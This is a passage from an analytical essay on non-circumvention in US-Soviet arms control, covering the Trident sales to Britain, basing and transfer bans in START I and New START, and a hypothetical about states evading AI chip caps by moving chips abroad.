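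The case is harder if the weapon is lawful when it is sold. Suppose the United States sells Britain a land-based missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, and Britain later mounts it on a frigate. The United States has not developed anything that Article IX forbids. Whether it has circumvented the article probably depends on what it knew and how much it helped with the conversion.

Carter seems to have wanted the clause to cover banned types, since he noted in 1977 that it should apply to weapons "limited or prevented" by SALT II. Brown's reported assurance is hard to reconcile with this. For about two years after the signing, the treaty's protocol would have barred both sides from deploying ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, but not from developing them. If Brown meant that the United States could supply such missiles during that time, an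 ally could have deployed missiles that the protocol barred the United States from deploying. He may have meant only shorter-range missiles, or deliveries after the protocol expired.

Blueprints show most clearly how the test of effect differs from the test of conduct. Suppose the United States gives Britain the drawings for a submarine missile that both superpowers may deploy. The drawings could lead to a larger British force, so Moscow could have complained under its own draft of Article XIII, and draft Article XIV specifically mentioned blueprints. Under Article XII the complaint would probably fail, because SALT II does not limit how many drawings the United States may have, so sharing them would not circumvent any limit. A complaint about drawings for a banned type would be stronger, because the United States would be helping an ally towards a weapon that it had promised not to develop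 itself.

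## The sale of Trident missiles to Britain as a test of the clause

When John Hunt warned in 1977 that a non-circumvention clause would invite Soviet claims, the British government was about to start looking for a replacement for Polaris. Less than three years later, the United States agreed to sell Britain a submarine missile of a kind that SALT II limited. The historian Suzanne Doyle reconstructed the negotiations from British and American archives in *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, and the two governments published the letters that concluded them.

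Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, the United States supplied the missiles, and Britain built the submarines and warheads. Britain would acquire and operate its Trident force on the same basis, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (1980).

In December 1977 a Cabinet committee learned that Polaris would last until about 1993 and that a successor could take fifteen years to develop. It thought a wholly British missile would probably cost too much and perform too poorly. Britain could instead buy the American Trident C4, switch to cruise missiles or work with France. Even working with France would probably have required American consent, because British weapons relied heavily on American technology.

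### Why MIRVs made the sale sensitive

The Trident C4, also called Trident I, was a MIRVed missile that could carry up to eight warheads. British planners wanted to be able to destroy Moscow despite its missile defences, and more warheads made those defences less effective. But MIRVs were among the weapons the superpowers were trying hardest to limit. Many arms control advocates thought they made a first strike more tempting.

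The United States had already refused Britain this technology once. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) includes documents showing that Britain asked in 1973 about Poseidon, the MIRVed submarine missile of the time. James Schlesinger, who was about to become defence secretary, advised against a sale. He thought giving Britain MIRVs would be hard to defend because American negotiators had rejected bans on MIRVed submarine missiles and on transfers. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also expected trouble in Congress and did not want Britain to get far ahead of France. Britain instead developed Chevaline, an improvement to Polaris that gave each missile two warheads and decoys.

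Duff and Mason, the officials who studied how to replace Polaris, recommended the MIRVed C4 in their December 1978 report. They thought the planned American interpretive statement, and Brown's remark to senators about it, had removed most of the legal risk.

Duff and Mason were less sure about the politics, and found it "difficult to judge" whether Washington would supply MIRVs. The two superpowers intended to seek large reductions in SALT III, the next round of talks. A much stronger British force would give Moscow another reason to demand that British and French missiles be counted in that round. Britain could not easily avoid the problem by buying the C4 without MIRVs. The Ministry of Defence later estimated that the redesign would at least double the missile system's cost.

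### The delays of 1979 and 1980

On 5 January 1979, at the Guadeloupe summit, Prime Minister James Callaghan asked Carter privately about Trident. Carter said he saw "no objection" to supplying the C4 with MIRVs. His staff had not expected the question or studied it in depth. When Callaghan wrote in March to put the conversation on record, Carter replied more cautiously that he was willing to hold talks, but he did not mention Trident and warned against presuming their outcome.

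A list of Margaret Thatcher's papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation includes a minute from Hunt on SALT II and non-circumvention dated 21 May, less than three weeks after she became prime minister. Around the same time, Burr reports, Vance assured the new defence secretary, Francis Pym, that SALT would not limit American commitments to transfer technology. But in August David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, told British officials that the administration had not yet decided whether to take the "major step" of supplying MIRVs.

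In October Brzezinski, Brown and Vance advised Carter to agree to a sale but to ask Britain to postpone its formal request. They wanted to wait until the Senate had voted on SALT II and NATO had decided, in December, whether to base new American missiles in Europe. They thought an early Trident deal might give reluctant allies an excuse to refuse the new missiles and give the Soviet Union "further incentive to scuttle SALT". Carter wrote to Thatcher on 15 October that his answer would be "affirmative", and asked her to wait until they met in December. Ten days later, as Hansard (1979) records, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was satisfied with American assurances about Article XII, although there was still no agreement on the missiles.

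NATO approved its missiles in December, but at the end of November Aaron had told Robert Wade-Gery, the chief British negotiator, that Carter now wanted to wait until the Senate had ratified SALT II. Most observers expected the Senate to insist on amendments, and the White House feared that Moscow would respond by demanding that the United States abandon the British deal. Thatcher tried to change Carter's mind in Washington on 17 December and failed, but he told her that if Congress rejected SALT II, he would have no further obstacle to agreeing.

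The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a week later. In early February 1980, after Carter had shelved the treaty, Aaron told the British that the timing of their request no longer depended on ratification. But Carter still wanted to delay. Critics at home and abroad were accusing him of overreacting to the invasion, and he thought a missile sale would look like another overreaction.

Carter's advisers argued about it again in mid-March. Brzezinski would have preferred to wait until 1981, because a Soviet reaction could hurt Carter politically before the presidential election. Vance and Brown answered that Britain could not count on a commitment in 1981, and that further delay could cause damaging leaks and even endanger SALT. James Thomson, who worked for Brzezinski, wanted to "forget the SALT link". According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, the White House decided on 17 March to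 conclude the agreement.

### The agreements of 1980 and 1982

*Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom* (Carter and Thatcher, 1980) records the agreement in two short letters. On 10 July Thatcher asked for enough missiles for four or possibly five submarines, with MIRVs and "less only the warheads themselves". Carter agreed on 14 July, and Pym told the Commons the next day.

Thatcher also wrote in her letter that she understood the cooperation to be "consistent with the present and prospective international obligations of both parties". "Prospective" presumably referred to the unratified SALT II. The president agreed to supply the missiles as she had proposed but did not comment on this statement. Neither letter mentioned Article XII.

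Both governments presented the sale as a continuation of existing cooperation. Thatcher asked for the missiles "in continuation of the cooperation" under the 1963 Polaris Sales Agreement, and the White House statement *Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom* (1980) traced that cooperation back to the Second World War. *A Foregone Conclusion?* (Doyle 2015) explains that the two governments also kept the old legal form, amending the 1963 agreement to cover the C4. This continuity helped both sides because Carter had publicly said that SALT II would not affect existing patterns of cooperation.

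In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to replace the C4 in American service with the larger Trident D5, or Trident II, so a British C4 force would have depended on parts and support for a missile that the US Navy no longer used. Reagan and Thatcher (1982) exchanged new letters on 11 March 1982. Thatcher asked for the D5 with MIRVs but without warheads, and repeated her sentence about international obligations almost word for word. Weinberger (1982), Reagan's defence secretary, confirmed that the Polaris Sales Agreement would be the general pattern for this sale too.

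The D5 was more accurate than the C4 and had a longer range. It could carry fourteen warheads, the most that SALT II allowed on a submarine-launched missile. In *A Foregone Conclusion?*, an article on the 1982 deal, Doyle reports that the Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, worried that a D5 force would be harder to keep out of future arms control talks. The Reagan administration was not concerned about the effect on arms control, but bargained hard over money and Britain's spending on conventional forces.

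### How much the British force would grow

Four Trident submarines would carry 64 missiles, as many as the Polaris force, but the number of warheads could rise a great deal, as the table shows for the C4.

| | Polaris with Chevaline | Trident C4, four submarines | Trident C4, five submarines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Missiles as a share of the 2,250 ceiling | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
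| MIRVed missiles as a share of the 1,200 limit | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Warheads, if every missile carried a full load | 128 | 512 | 640 |

The shares are for comparison only. British officials told Aaron in 1979 that the MIRVed C4 would let them keep about 250 warheads "on station". Two fully loaded submarines would carry 256, and the Ministry of Defence expected to need a fleet of five to keep two on patrol at all times.

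The ministry argued that the new force would not disturb the balance between East and West. If the Soviet Union stayed within SALT II, it said, even five submarines would carry about as many missiles relative to Soviet missiles and other delivery systems as Polaris had in 1970, and rather fewer warheads relative to Soviet warheads. An American paper of 1980, which Burr summarises, put the British missiles and warheads at 7 per cent of total Soviet strategic forces, the same as in 1970.

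The comparison describes the balance fairly, but it would not have answered the Soviet objection. Both sides' arsenals had grown since 1970, so Britain could have a much larger force at the same ratio. SALT II would also have stopped the Soviet Union from responding to extra British warheads by building launchers above its ceiling. Still, an increase of a few hundred warheads was small beside the thousands each superpower had.

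Britain never deployed close to the maximum. Burr wrote in 2021 that each of the four British submarines could carry eight missiles and forty warheads, although more would be possible. At that level, the fleet would carry 32 missiles and 160 warheads, with half as many missiles as the Polaris force.

### The sale under a transfer ban

The Soviet draft Article XIV of 1975 would have prohibited the sale, because Trident missiles were strategic offensive arms and Britain was another state. The draft did not limit the ban to new recipients or to increases in an ally's force, so it would have applied even though Britain was replacing one American missile with another. It would also have prohibited the technical help that came with the missiles, including the American drawings that British designers needed to build submarines around them.

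The two governments also could not have avoided the draft's restrictions by calling the deal a lease. The letters refer to a purchase, but Doyle describes the later arrangement as one in which Britain leases its missiles and does not own any individual missile. A ban on transfers would have covered that arrangement, though a ban on sales might not have, because the missiles still went to sea in British submarines under British command.

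One transfer ban did apply to the sale. In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", or control over them, to any recipient. That included Britain, even though it already had nuclear weapons. In February 1982 Denzil Davies, a Labour MP, asked why the Trident sale would not break this promise. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, replied that the article does not mention delivery systems and that Britain would design and make its own warheads, as it had for Polaris (Hansard, 1982).

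Blaker's reading fits the text. A missile without a warhead is not an explosive device, and the treaty's separate ban on helping others to make nuclear weapons covers only help to states that have none. The two governments had divided the work this way in 1963, five years before the treaty existed, so the arrangement was not devised to get round it.

Article I strictly limits who may receive nuclear weapons, but under this reading only the warhead counts as a weapon. A country could therefore supply every other part of a nuclear missile and still comply, even if the missile had no non-nuclear use. The Soviet draft Article XIV, by contrast, would have covered the missile itself.

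Opponents of Trident also made a broader argument from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Bob Cryer, another Labour MP, had argued in 1979 that Britain, as a party to the treaty, should consider phasing out Polaris. Sir Ian Gilmour answered that Britain could not be circumventing the treaty by keeping weapons it already had (Hansard, 1979). The Ministry of Defence added in 1980 that the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to give up their forces unilaterally or let them decay. These answers defend keeping a nuclear force, but neither really addresses whether Britain could increase its possible warheads several-fold and still keep a promise to work towards disarmament.

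### The sale under Article XII

The sale was lawful on the American reading of Article XII. The C4 was a modern replacement for Polaris, and Carter had promised that the treaty would not prevent modernisation. The argument that the sale continued existing cooperation was less convincing, because the United States had never sold Britain a MIRVed missile and had refused to do so in 1973. Aaron himself called the transfer of MIRVs a major step. The legal case for the sale therefore depended mainly on the promise about modernisation, which is not in Article XII and which the Soviet Union had not accepted.

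Burr writes that SALT II did not exclude the transfer of delivery technology to countries that had already received it. This is close to the American position, but the treaty does not distinguish between old and new recipients. A written exception for existing cooperation first appeared in a later treaty.

The Soviet reading is harder to apply, because Moscow seems to have had both a narrow worry and a broad claim. The worry was that Washington would secretly pass forbidden weapons to its allies. The Trident sale does not fit that description, because the two governments announced it and SALT II permitted the United States to deploy the missile. The broad reading, which critics attributed to Moscow, was that any transfer of cruise missiles was circumvention. If that reading also applied to ballistic missiles, the sale broke Article XII.

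Between these two positions, the best Soviet argument would have rested on the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles. Britain was replacing 64 missiles that had no MIRVs with at least 64 that did. The treaty would not count the new missiles, but they would add to the type of force it restricted most closely. A Soviet lawyer could also have quoted the American paper of 1980. Its list of the sale's benefits included more "striking power" for NATO and the assignment of the missiles to targets chosen by NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American officer.

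There are two good answers to this argument. First, Britain could withdraw the missiles from NATO's plans if it judged that supreme national interests were at stake, so they were far from being an American force under a British flag. Second, even if SALT II had entered into force, it would have expired at the end of 1985. Britain did not plan to replace Polaris until the early 1990s, and its first Trident submarine went on patrol in about 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Moscow could have complained about the contract or the shared technology while the treaty applied, but no British Trident missile would have been at sea to affect the balance it regulated.

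### The Soviet response and the cause of the delay

Neither *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* nor Burr's collection records a Soviet protest against the sale. Both draw on American and British files, so they could have missed a complaint in the Soviet press or archives. In 1979, before the sale, Soviet officials were saying that their medium-range missiles offset British and French forces. This was Moscow's long-standing argument for counting allied weapons, and it did not depend on where the weapons came from. Britain gave Moscow no formal occasion to object. In 1985 the government told Gerald Kaufman, a Labour MP, that it had not formally notified the Soviet Union of its decision to buy Trident (Hansard 1985).

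The Soviet complaint that mattered in 1979 was therefore one that American officials imagined. According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, Moscow would probably have argued that supplying MIRVs broke the spirit of the non-circumvention clause, and its reaction could have reduced Senate support for the treaty. This is a reasonable reconstruction, but the Americans quoted there warned of the Soviets scuttling SALT or demanding an end to the British deal, and did not mention Article XII. British officials thought Washington was worried about how more British warheads would affect Soviet willingness to accept deep cuts in SALT III.

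The delay also had other causes. In October 1979 Carter's advisers were as worried about NATO's decision on new missiles as about SALT. In February 1980, with ratification no longer an issue, Carter put the sale off again because of criticism at home and among the allies. Ratification alone held up the deal for only about a month, between late November 1979 and the invasion of Afghanistan.

Even then, the clause may have added little to the pressure that any arms talks would have created. In 1973, before the two sides had agreed on a non-circumvention clause, the effect on SALT was already one reason for refusing Britain MIRVs. The clause gave Moscow better words for a complaint, and Hunt was right to expect American officials to take that possibility seriously. But once Carter had given up on ratification and Reagan had come to office, they had much less reason to care. The wording of Article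 XII was the same in December 1979, when Carter turned Thatcher down, as in March 1982, when the Americans offered Britain a more powerful missile before it had asked for one.

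## Basing abroad and existing cooperation in later treaties

A government that sends a missile to an allied country may be either transferring it or basing it there. After a transfer, the ally commands the missile, as Britain commands its Tridents. The rival then faces a second government, and the missile may no longer count toward any country's total. When a government bases a missile abroad, it still owns the missile, sends its own crews and decides whether to fire, but the missile is closer to its target.

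Article IX of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned both transferring these systems to other states and deploying them abroad. A ban on transfers alone would have allowed the United States to build interceptor sites in West Germany and staff them with Americans, while a ban on deployment abroad alone would have allowed it to sell the interceptors to the West German army.

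SALT II had no specific rule on transferring offensive missiles or basing them abroad. If Moscow objected to either, it could rely only on the general promise in Article XII not to circumvent the treaty.

### The Soviet charge over missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to base 572 new American missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The Pershings would go to West Germany, and the cruise missiles to Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. American units would operate all of them. The first missiles arrived in November 1983, and on 27 January 1984 the Soviet Union charged that they circumvented SALT II through other states. Four days earlier, Reagan had sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of breaking several arms control agreements, so the Soviet charge was probably in part a counter-accusation.

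The best argument for the charge comes from the treaty's definition of an intercontinental missile. Article II of *SALT II* (1979) covers land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, which it describes as the shortest distance between the continental territories of the two countries. That threshold is based on each side firing from its own territory. A Pershing II could fly only about 1,800 kilometres, but from West Germany it could reach the western Soviet Union. The United States could therefore add missiles that reached some of the same targets as intercontinental ones without raising its total under the treaty.

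The addition was fairly large. Each cruise missile launcher held four missiles, so the full plan required 224 launchers. That was a tenth of the SALT II ceiling of 2,250 and more than three times as many as a four-submarine British Trident force would have.

The United States rejected the charge and continued the deployment. The treaty text supported its position, because SALT II set no limit on ballistic missiles of the Pershing's range that the deployment could circumvent. The protocol on cruise missiles would have expired at the end of 1981, two years before the first cruise missiles arrived. Soviet negotiators had also asked in 1975 for a promise not to build up forward-based forces, but the signed treaty did not include one.

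Washington could add that the Soviet SS-20 was exempt from SALT II under the same range threshold. But the SS-20 threatened America's allies and could not reach the continental United States from its bases, while the Pershing II could reach Soviet territory, which weakens the comparison.

A convincing case of circumvention would have involved missiles that SALT II limited and that stayed under American command. The Trident sale met only the first condition, since Britain would command the missiles, and the missiles in Europe at issue in the 1984 charge met only the second. A Soviet lawyer could still have relied on the words "in any other manner", but would have had to explain which provision of the treaty the United States had circumvented.

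Nobody ever ruled on the charge. The two governments ended the dispute with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing II and the SS-20.

### Bomber bases and START I

The next day, negotiators met in Washington to discuss START, the treaty that would replace SALT II. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, led the Soviet side and Paul Nitze the American. According to the State Department's record, Akhromeyev warned that without a limit on sea-launched cruise missiles, a party could "easily circumvent the START limits". He was using the word more broadly than in the 1984 charge, because he was concerned that the United States would build thousands of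 missiles that the treaty did not count, without involving an ally.

The Americans replied that they did not know how to verify such a limit, and they kept it out of the treaty. Instead, each side declared that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes these declarations as politically binding, so either government could abandon its declaration without legal penalty. The ceiling was also higher than the number of missiles the United States then planned to have.

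Akhromeyev's other complaint was that Soviet bombers flew only from Soviet territory, while the United States had forward bases in Spain, Guam and elsewhere. A bomber with less distance to fly needs less fuel and can carry more cruise missiles. Unlike the Pershing II, an American bomber would count toward the American total wherever it was based, but it could do more damage from a base nearer the Soviet Union.

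In START I, signed on 31 July 1991, each party undertook not to base the arms limited by the treaty outside its national territory (State Department, *START Treaty*, Article V, paragraph 28). According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the eighth agreed statement clarifies that this ban concerns permanent bases equipped for long-term operations. Missile submarines could still visit foreign ports, and bombers could operate from abroad temporarily. A government had to inform the other side if its bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days, or within 48 hours if it had more than 30 of them abroad at once.

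These rules answered only part of Akhromeyev's complaint. They ruled out a permanent bomber base in Spain, but the United States counted Guam as national territory. The Soviet Union could ask for an explanation if it suspected that a temporary stay had become permanent, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect a site in a third country.

The United States gave up little by agreeing to START I's ban on basing abroad. Its last foreign base for missile submarines, at Holy Loch in Scotland, closed in 1992, before the treaty entered into force. The ban also covered only arms that START I limited, so it would not have kept the Pershing II, which the INF Treaty eliminated, out of West Germany.

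### The transfer ban and the exception for Britain

START I also contains the ban on transfers that the Soviet Union had sought in 1975. In the first of the *Agreed Statements*, the parties agree not to transfer to third states any of the strategic arms that the treaty limits. The agreed statements were legally part of the treaty, and changing one required amending the treaty.

The ban is narrower than the Soviet draft Article XIV. It does not mention components, blueprints or help with development, so a government could apparently still send drawings. The treaty's counting rules partly cover components. If a type of missile is stored and moved in stages, its first stage counts as the whole missile, so a government could not avoid the ban by delivering such a missile in pieces.

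The same agreed statement makes an exception for existing cooperation. Neither the transfer ban nor Article XVI, which forbids commitments to others that conflict with the treaty, applies to "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations" between a party and a third state that existed at signature. The United States had declared on its own in 1979 that cooperation with its allies would continue, and in 1991 the Soviet Union signed a text that said so.

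The text names no country, but according to the American analysis both sides acknowledged that only the US-British arrangement qualified. The United States also had to notify Moscow of transfers under it. The exception does not apply to the ban on basing, so the United States could sell Britain missiles for British submarines, but it could not have used its long cooperation with Britain to justify basing its own missile submarines in Scotland.

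Britain's exemption created a possible loophole in the rules on testing. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and forbade the parties to test a missile with more. Britain had made no such promise, so it could have tested an American-built Trident II with extra warheads, and American engineers could have learned from the flight. This would have come close to the kind of circumvention through another state that Article XII of SALT II addressed.

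American negotiators insisted that Britain could test and deploy the missile with any number of warheads without this being circumvention. On 11 July 1990 they added a rule that helped close the loophole, under which the United States would treat any long-range missile launched from its own soil as American, and so subject to all the treaty's limits. Those limits would not apply to a British missile launched from a British submarine. The chief Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied.

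The rule was needed partly because the two forces were closely connected. Britain's spare missiles were to be stored at Kings Bay in Georgia, and American stations would help track British test flights. The treaty did not regulate that help, so American engineers could still learn something from a British test at sea. The account of Soviet satisfaction comes from a document that American officials wrote to explain the treaty to the Senate, and they had reason to present the matter as closed. Moscow issued at least two statements of its own on non-circumvention, the second dated the day the treaty was signed.

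### The wording of New START

START I expired in December 2009 after 15 years in force. During talks on its successor, the American delegation proposed moving the transfer ban and the exception into the main text. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), a secret cable that WikiLeaks later published, describes the 29 October discussion.

The Russian negotiator, Koshelev, at first thought the ban unnecessary because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade transfers of nuclear weapons. Ambassador Ries of the United States replied that the new ban went further. Koshelev said he had heard the argument from Ukrainian colleagues, whose country had strategic arms but no nuclear weapons. The British government had relied on the same distinction between missile and warhead to defend the Trident sale.

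Koshelev then asked for the ban to cover transfers to "third Parties" instead of "third States". He gave the United Nations and Osama bin Laden as examples of non-state recipients, which Ries called somewhat far-fetched. A Russian colleague, Admiral Kuznetsov, pointed out that international organisations have armed forces and asked more directly whether the United States intended to transfer nuclear weapons to NATO.

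Dean, an American delegate, noticed that the change would make the ban cover every kind of recipient, while the exception would protect cooperation only with another state. The United States could not then defend a transfer to NATO as existing cooperation. Kuznetsov said that Russia did not object to the arrangement with Britain, and Koshelev said that Russia had no such arrangements.

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on strategic arms, in April 2010. Article XIII bans transfers to "third parties" but exempts existing patterns of cooperation with a "third State". Article IV, paragraph 11, repeats the ban on basing abroad, again allowing port visits and temporary bomber deployments. The table compares the four treaties.

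| | ABM Treaty (1972) | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer of limited arms | Banned (Article IX) | No specific rule | Banned (First Agreed Statement) | Banned (Article XIII) |
| Basing them abroad | Banned (Article IX) | No specific rule | Banned (Article V, paragraph 28) | Banned (Article IV, paragraph 11) |
| Exception for existing cooperation | None | None | For transfers, not basing | For transfers, not basing |
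| General promise not to circumvent | None | Article XII | None | None |

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used the single extension it allowed in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023. No treaty has limited American or Russian strategic arms since it expired, so neither the transfer ban nor the exception has any legal effect.

### Whether a successor missile counts as existing cooperation

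The exception clearly covered the Trident II. Britain had agreed to buy it in 1982, and Article III of START I lists it among the types of missile that existed at signature. It is less clear whether the exception would have covered a new, more capable missile that the United States developed later and offered to Britain. The question never arose, because both navies kept the Trident II in service.

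On a strict reading, the exception protects only cooperation that existed on the day of signature, so it does not cover a later contract for a new missile. If "existing" cooperation included every later improvement, Britain could replace its whole force with better weapons, and the transfer ban would never restrain the one relationship in which transfers happened.

The wording favours a broader reading. The parties exempted "patterns of cooperation, including obligations", so a pattern must include more than the obligations in force at the time. By 1991 this pattern already included replacement, since the United States and Britain had twice extended the Polaris agreement to a more capable missile. On 9 December 1989 the United States had also told the Soviet side in a formal statement that it was committed to "maintaining and modernizing" the British force. Having heard this before signing,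 the Soviet government would have struggled to claim later that the exception covered only the current missile.

The case for treating a successor missile as part of existing cooperation was stronger still under New START. In December 2006, more than three years before the treaty was signed, President George W. Bush assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that any replacement for the Trident II would be compatible with the launch system of Britain's new submarines, or could be made so. That assurance made a successor part of the existing relationship, although Russia could argue that Bush had promised compatibility and not a sale.

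Such arguments could still cause trouble, as they did over radars. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's own territory, facing outward. The United States already had radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England when it signed, and in the 1980s it set out to replace them with much better ones, which it called modernisation. At the meeting of December 1987, Akhromeyev said the Soviet side considered both radars violations. The treaty restricted radars deployed "in the future", and the two governments disagreed about whether that included a new radar on an old site.

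The negotiating record makes the British exception clearer than that, at least for another submarine missile of the same general kind. Selling Britain land-based intercontinental missiles or heavy bombers, neither of which the United States was supplying to it in 1991, would be much harder to defend. A sale to France would not qualify, since the parties had acknowledged only the pattern of cooperation with Britain.

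A bigger weakness is that the exception doesn't limit how many missiles Britain could buy. If Britain had ordered several hundred Trident IIs for a much larger fleet, the missile, buyer and agreement would have stayed the same, so the sale would have fitted the exception's wording better than a modest purchase of a new model. Moscow could have asked for the consultations that Article XVI provides when the parties disagree about such commitments. If those failed, it could have withdrawn from START I on six months' notice by declaring that the sale had jeopardised its supreme interests.

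## Whether moving chips to a friendly country evades a cap

The missile treaties had separate rules for weapons that a government gives to an ally and weapons that it bases on an ally's soil. Chips blur that distinction, because a company can sell its chips to a foreign owner and go on using them over a network. Suppose that state A has agreed to a national cap and moves some of its chips to a friendly state, C. The claim that this evades the cap rests on five premises:

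1. Once the chips are abroad, the counting rule no longer charges them to A.
2. C has no cap, or has room under one.
3. A can replace the chips at home.
4. A keeps the use of the chips it moved.
5. A's rival, B, cannot detect the move or answer it.

If the first three hold, A and C together can have more chips than the cap allows A, without A's official total rising. If the fourth also holds, the extra chips are A's in practice. The fifth affects how much A gains, but it isn't needed to show evasion, because A can evade the cap even if B can see it happening.

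### Three million chips in an invented case

Suppose a treaty caps A and B at 10 million standard chips each, and each holds exactly that many. This assumes a larger world stock than in December 2025, when *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, put the total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. A's companies ship 3 million chips to C, which has not signed the treaty and has no chips of its own. They then buy 3 million new ones to replace them at home.

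If A's companies still own and use the chips in C, A's usable total (the number of chips it can compute on) is 13 million. Its official total is 10 million under a host rule, because only 10 million are on its soil. Under an owner rule or a user rule, the official total is 13 million, and A has broken the cap.

Now suppose that A's companies sell the 3 million chips to a company in C and lease them back for ten years. A can still use 13 million chips while the lease lasts. The owner rule now gives A 10 million, because C's company owns the rest, and only the user rule still gives 13 million. If A's companies instead sell the chips without leasing them back, A can use only 10 million, which is also the total under all three rules.

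| Millions of standard chips | A's official total, host rule | A's official total, owner rule | A's official total, user rule | A's usable total | A and C together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's companies keep the chips in C | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| They sell the chips and lease them back | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| They sell the chips outright | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

A gains the extra capacity by refilling the space at home. If it left that space empty, its usable total could not exceed 10 million. Every number in the table would be the same if A's companies moved nothing and instead had 3 million new chips delivered straight to C.

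The first premise therefore depends on the treaty's drafters, who could make it false by choosing a user rule. A could hardly object that chips in C are beyond its legal reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad, alongside the host's claim over its territory. In the paper's sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value. However, the paper could not identify any operator for 53 per cent of the projects. A rule based on owners or users would need much better records than the public ones.

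### Room, electricity and new chips

If C has not signed the treaty, it can hold any number of chips. If C is a party with a cap of 4 million chips and holds only 1 million, it can take 3 million more without breaking the treaty. B then has less reason to complain, because it accepted C's cap when it signed. But B may have assumed that C would add chips only for its own use.

C also needs electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW), so 3 million would need about 3 gigawatts (GW). Scaled down from the 30 GW figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that would be around 2.5 per cent of generating capacity in Japan, 5 per cent in France and 9 per cent in Britain. Those countries could carry such a load, though it would be heavy, while a small ally would have to build power stations first.

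Construction also takes time. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The wait for electricity can be longer. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, though a builder can order them while waiting for a grid connection. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than 1 GW itself.

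These are mostly American figures, and C might build faster if its government wanted the project. But A could not sign a cap in January and have 3 GW running abroad by summer unless it had begun building during the negotiations. In a treaty meant to last ten years, a delay of three or four years would weaken the objection to the move but not remove it.

Refilling at home is easier because the buildings, cooling and grid connections are already there. But A still has to get the chips, and few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the treaty controlled production, or if B had influence over one of these suppliers, A might be unable to buy 3 million more chips.

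Without such controls, scarcity is a poor objection, because a cap matters only if A could otherwise get more chips than the cap allows. If chips were too scarce for A to replace the ones it moved abroad, the shortage would be limiting A and the treaty would have very little effect.

### The host's power over the chips

C's government can cut the power, block the network or send police into the building. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese competitors or try to seize control of the chips. A host may also fail to protect the chips. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress told Broadband Breakfast that Iran has targeted data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

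But C would not control everything the chips need. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that computing power has no single point of capture because it depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software and energy. C would have the building and the electricity, while A's companies might control the software and the supply of replacements. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, says Washington might require a Saudi operator to drop Chinese customers if it wants more American hardware. The supplier would then decide who could use chips on another state's territory.

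Chips also produce results every day, so if C cut A off after two years, A would still have whatever it had computed, including any models it had trained and copied home. C's power to do this makes A's extra capacity less reliable, and a cautious government would keep its most sensitive work at home, but the extra capacity still has some value.

C may also want the chips for itself. Many governments promote domestic data centres to reduce their dependence on others, and Richardson and colleagues cite policies in India and the European Union. A host that supplies 3 GW would have good reason to ask for a share. If C's companies took 1 million of the 3 million chips, A's usable total would fall to 12 million. This would do little to reassure B, because A's ally would be using those million chips.

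### Training one model across distant sites

A technical objection is that chips in C may be of little use for training A's largest models. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, then exchanges the resulting adjustments to the model with the other groups before starting the next batch. Over long distances, this exchange can take longer than the computation.

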